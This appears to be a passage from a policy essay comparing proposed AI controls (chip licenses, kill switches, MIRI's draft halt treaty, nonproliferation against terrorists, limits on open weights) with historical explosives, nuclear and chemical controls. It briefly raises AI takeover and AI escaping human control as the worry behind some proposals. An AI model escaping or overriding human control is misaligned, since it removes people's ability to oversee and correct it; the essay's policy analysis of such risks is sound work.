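An offline license would give a chip something like the shelf life of Semtex. A diverted chip would work until its usage allowance ran out, and its new holder would then have to request more. Location checks alone lack this safeguard, since they do not stop a missing chip from working. Intel already activates some features of its server processors after the sale, which provides a commercial precedent.

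The comparison with shelf life fails on the question of who controls renewal. Any approved customer could replace Semtex that got too old, but a body that issues chip licenses could refuse a whole country at once. A pause is meant to allow such a refusal, but a government that expected one would try hard not to depend on those chips. American lawmakers have so far avoided the idea, and the Chip Security Act expressly does not require a kill switch. A kill switch would therefore be hard to install without an agreement between the United States and China.

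The limit would also need frequent changes as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by experts, and regulators with the power to act quickly. The explosives treaty would be a poor model for this, because a change to its technical annex takes almost a year even when nobody objects. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a limit set this way would be about three times too high when it took effect.

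### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would lead to human extinction. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch," the legal and technical ability to halt frontier AI everywhere, and eventually to use it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes how that could work:

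- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on making general AI more capable, or on anything that would undermine verification.
- The United States and China lead an executive council, and each can check compliance for itself.

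People could keep using current models. New ones would be small by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit on training compute.

The numbers are fairly consistent with each other. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore train a modest model, but training a forbidden one would take too long to be useful.

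The same 16 chips could run many already published models, and nobody outside the building would notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of models would take more invasive measures, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

Rival governments agreed on the explosives treaty, but marking explosives required little sacrifice from their armies. By contrast, MIRI's proposed treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and China to stop trying to overtake it.

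The 1991 treaty could also begin without some of the main producers, but a halt to AI development needs nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose first offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure, then using sanctions, and finally disrupting any project that continued.

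The ban on research follows the same reasoning as the advice to control many chemicals at once. If governments limited only chips, developers would progress through better algorithms instead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

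Enforcing the research ban would be difficult. The United States declined to ban bomb-making instructions even after the Oklahoma City bombing, and it could not contain encryption software. Scher and colleagues point instead to restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programs. But many of those people work for companies that make money from better AI. Governments employed most weapons scientists and could give them other work.

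Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They consider the alternative worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. The history of bombings can't settle that argument, but it does support their suggestion to begin with transparency measures, since governments more readily accept duties that place little burden on them.

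### Keeping AI from terrorists

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a nonproliferation policy aimed at terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers would build safeguards into the models they offer to the public. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls their proposal an unusually clear statement of a common view that she thinks is probably wrong.

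Controls on explosive precursors are the closest precedent because they also try to keep small groups from getting small amounts of a common product. They suggest that tracking chips would do little against terrorists. Afghanistan's insurgents needed only a small share of Pakistan's fertilizer for bombs, and running a downloaded model takes an even smaller share of the world's chips.

Toner argues that the problem gets worse with time. Training the best current model takes more and more computing, so a policy aimed at the frontier covers few developers. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets rapidly cheaper once someone has achieved it. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first governments could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land,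 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

There is no such trend for fertilizer. A truck bomb needs about as much of it today as in 1995, which helps explain how Britain's limit could hamper the IRA for 19 years. Chip controls against terrorists would probably help for a much shorter time than the fertilizer limit did in Northern Ireland.

The fertilizer comparison understates how well AI safeguards can work, because a company that runs its own model can screen every request. That protection lasts only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

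### Preparing during the delay

Toner instead proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares. Governments could help power companies secure their systems, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Software companies could use the best models to strengthen their defenses before attackers have anything similar. She still supports modest delays in releasing open models because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of new models' capabilities also lengthen it.

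Sastry and colleagues had similarly suggested that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also argued that limiting AI's development and spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block beneficial uses.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more critical of nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think it can gain a few months at most, and that it leaves society dependent on a single barrier that could be broken by one advance that makes training cheaper. They also expect governments that try to maintain the barrier to demand ever more power over what people may publish. They see a better model in the automated tools that have for years found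 software flaws on a scale no person could match. The tools were free to everyone and helped defenders more than attackers.

Airport screening is the closest precedent for this approach. It depends on a checkpoint that everyone has to pass through, and some defenses against AI misuse can use a similar one. For example, an attacker who needs made-to-order DNA usually has to buy it from a company that can check the order. Hacking has no such checkpoint, so a few months of warning may be enough to tighten DNA screening but not to fix much of the world's software.

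Screening DNA is also an input control, so part of the alternative to controlling AI is to control something else.

MIRI's researchers doubt that defense can keep up with attack. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to make attack cheap and defense nearly impossible, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that even if defenders can eventually win, attackers may have time to strike first. Barnett and Scher raise the same objection to relying on investment in defensive technology.

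Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack still takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can restrict or monitor some of these. The rarity of large bombings in the United States offers some support for this, though AI may supply some of the practical skill that a bomb manual can't. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several dangers arrive together. She does not offer adaptation as an answer to AI that escapes human control.

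### Limits on publishing weights

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists. Model locking, from the pause-button proposal, could enforce a broader rule in hardware by preventing anyone from using a new model outside approved facilities until an oversight body supplied the key.

The American law on bomb-making instructions is the nearest precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed the narrower law. A general ban on open weights would probably face the same resistance, while a narrow one would have a better chance of passing. A ban that covered only models with expert-level virology skill would take little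 away from most users, and developers can test a model for that skill before releasing it.

Enforcement would be easier than in the precedent in one respect, because far fewer people can produce a frontier model than can write a bomb manual. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement would need China's participation. China has as much reason as any country to fear an engineered epidemic, which gives such an agreement a better basis than limits on chips, which China sees as an attempt to hold it back.

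Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong controls to specify where they would stop, such as whether they would also restrict the movement of researchers or require approval for every new model. Limiting controls to one named dangerous skill is a reasonably clear answer. A similar line would be harder to draw for hacking, because so much of it is ordinary programming.

### States and small groups

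Much of the disagreement comes from judging one control against two very different opponents.

| Control | Against a state or company training a leading model | Against a small group running a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Useful, because a hidden project needs thousands of chips | Weak, because a few missing chips are hard to notice |
| Pause button | Strong, if rivals accept the hardware | Little effect on models and chips already in circulation |
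| Treaty to halt development | Strong, if nearly all states join | Prevents more capable models but leaves existing ones |
| Limits on publishing weights | Weak, because states can train or steal models | Useful until another developer publishes |
| Safeguards and account checks | Limited, because states can use their own models | Useful until an equally good open model appears |

Toner says that when she presses supporters of nonproliferation, they often turn out to be at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists. She suspects they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. This can backfire, because someone who asks whether export controls would keep eight chips out of a terrorist's basement will correctly conclude that they wouldn't, and may then reject the controls altogether. Toner considers export controls much more realistic as a way to limit how many players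 can build the largest clusters.

### Is uranium a better comparison?

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of nuclear material with the production of AI models in an appendix. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which plants enrich to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which data centers use to train models that vary in how dangerous they are. A chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and isn't used up.

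Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material from the mine onward and closely watch "breakout time," the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Scher and colleagues apply the idea to their draft treaty. A country that kept its chips could quickly start a forbidden training run after leaving the treaty. If countries instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time so that people can keep using AI.

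Nuclear controls have an encouraging record. Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and they think the controls deserve some of the credit. But the controls did not stop North Korea, which built its weapons partly with help from illegal networks. The controls also took decades to develop, often in response to crises.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to reject comparing AI to nuclear technology. AI has many more ordinary uses. Nothing in AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, since smugglers can move chips and other countries can learn to make them. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees.

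The argument about withholding goes too far. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its models if it loses access to overseas computing power, so chips can be at least partly withheld. The argument about ordinary uses is stronger, and on that point explosives are a better guide than nuclear material. Millions of farmers buy fertilizer that can be made into explosives, but few people need enriched uranium, so nuclear inspectors have never had to pick out one dangerous buyer among millions. Bomb-makers could also switch materials, which is much harder for anyone who wants a nuclear weapon.

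A control that terrorists have never beaten also can't show how such controls fail or how long they last, whereas the IRA's bombing campaign shows both. Uranium is still the better precedent for a halt agreed between states, because nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with governments that hide nuclear work.

AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies instead, and lists ICAO among its models. Governments have an incentive to meet ICAO's aviation standards because they want their airlines to be able to land in other countries. A limit on AI would lack that incentive. ICAO also administers the explosives treaty, but under that treaty it can't inspect factories or reliably find out whether states comply. A similar body could work well for shared testing methods or incident reports, but it would be much less suited to a limit that some governments wanted to escape.

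### How long rules take

Governments signed the explosives treaty 26 months after Lockerbie, and it took effect nine and a half years after the bombing. Open-weight models match the best public closed ones after roughly two to seven months. If a closed model gained a dangerous skill today and governments moved as fast as they did after Lockerbie, an equally skilled open model would be available for at least 19 months before they signed a treaty and almost nine years before it took effect.

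Efficiency gains would also make fixed limits on computing outdated. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after nine and a half years about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. One H100 could perform that many in less than a day. The trend is unlikely to stay that steady for so long, and MIRI's proposed research ban is an attempt to stop it. But any AI treaty that took as long as the explosives treaty would need a way to revise its limits before it took effect.

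Some controls take effect much faster. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect without a comment period, although the gap it narrowed had existed since at least 2009. Controls can also end quickly, as when a new administration abandoned the export control on model weights after about four months.

Companies can also act before the law requires it, as Explosia did by marking Semtex and Moonshot did by filtering out hacking material. When a capability will spread within months, such early steps may be the only ones taken in time.

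### Two American chemical programs

Domestic rules can be as slow as treaties. In late 2007, in its spending law for the 2008 fiscal year, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department asked for comments in October 2008 and published a draft rule in August 2011, the Department of Homeland Security's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011). In 2019 it released a technical assessment by Sandia National Laboratories, according to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*. (CISA is the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

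The Department of Homeland Security had still not issued a final rule in September 2025, almost 18 years after the order. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed the program under "Long-Term Actions," a category for rules on which an agency expects to take no formal step for at least a year.

The second program did take effect, but Congress later let it lapse. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, required high-risk plants to protect their chemicals from theft and attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year renewal in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. Once the standards lapsed, the government could no longer enforce them. An effort to update them had begun with a request for ideas in August 2014 and ended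 in January 2025, when the government withdrew a draft it had never published, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025).

The standards do not appear to be back in force. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, recommended that the department give plants voluntary ways to check their staff for terrorist ties. According to the report, 89 million people lived or worked near a plant with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

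This history is a problem for critics of nonproliferation as well as its supporters. Securing chemical plants is the kind of patient defensive work that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and almost nobody in the House opposed it. But one senator's objection let the program expire, and Congress did not revive it over the next three years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at such work, and they suspect this is why restrictions on AI companies look tempting. A president can impose many of those restrictions without Congress.

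### Rules written after an attack

Even if the ammonium nitrate program had started on time, it would have covered only one chemical. The National Academies warned against "action bias during and after crises," the urge to act quickly whether or not the action fits the problem. They accepted that attacks will often drive policy, and advised officials to analyze options before an attack and write rules that can change as bombers change their methods.

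Scher and colleagues also want measures ready for when world leaders become alarmed. Their treaty is meant for alarm about superintelligence, but a terrorist attack might come first. Suppose a small group used a downloaded model, running on eight chips in an office, to shut down hospitals. Lawmakers would probably turn to bills they already had. Tighter limits on chip exports to China would not have prevented the attack. A limit on large training runs would not have helped either, because the model already existed. Cloud companies could not have checked the group, because it owned its chips.

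A ban on publishing weights might keep attackers from getting the next model, if foreign developers also complied, but it would not affect the one the group had used. Giving the hospitals money and staff to repair their systems would protect them sooner.

If the group had instead used a company's model through an ordinary account, better account checks would be the right response. Investigators might need months to find out which had happened, and Congress might act before they finished. Officials could prepare by working out now which control would stop each plausible kind of attack. They could also require regular reviews of any emergency rule. The lapse of the chemical-facility standards is a reason to keep such a rule in force until Congress changes it, because a rule with an expiry date can lapse even when almost everyone supports it.
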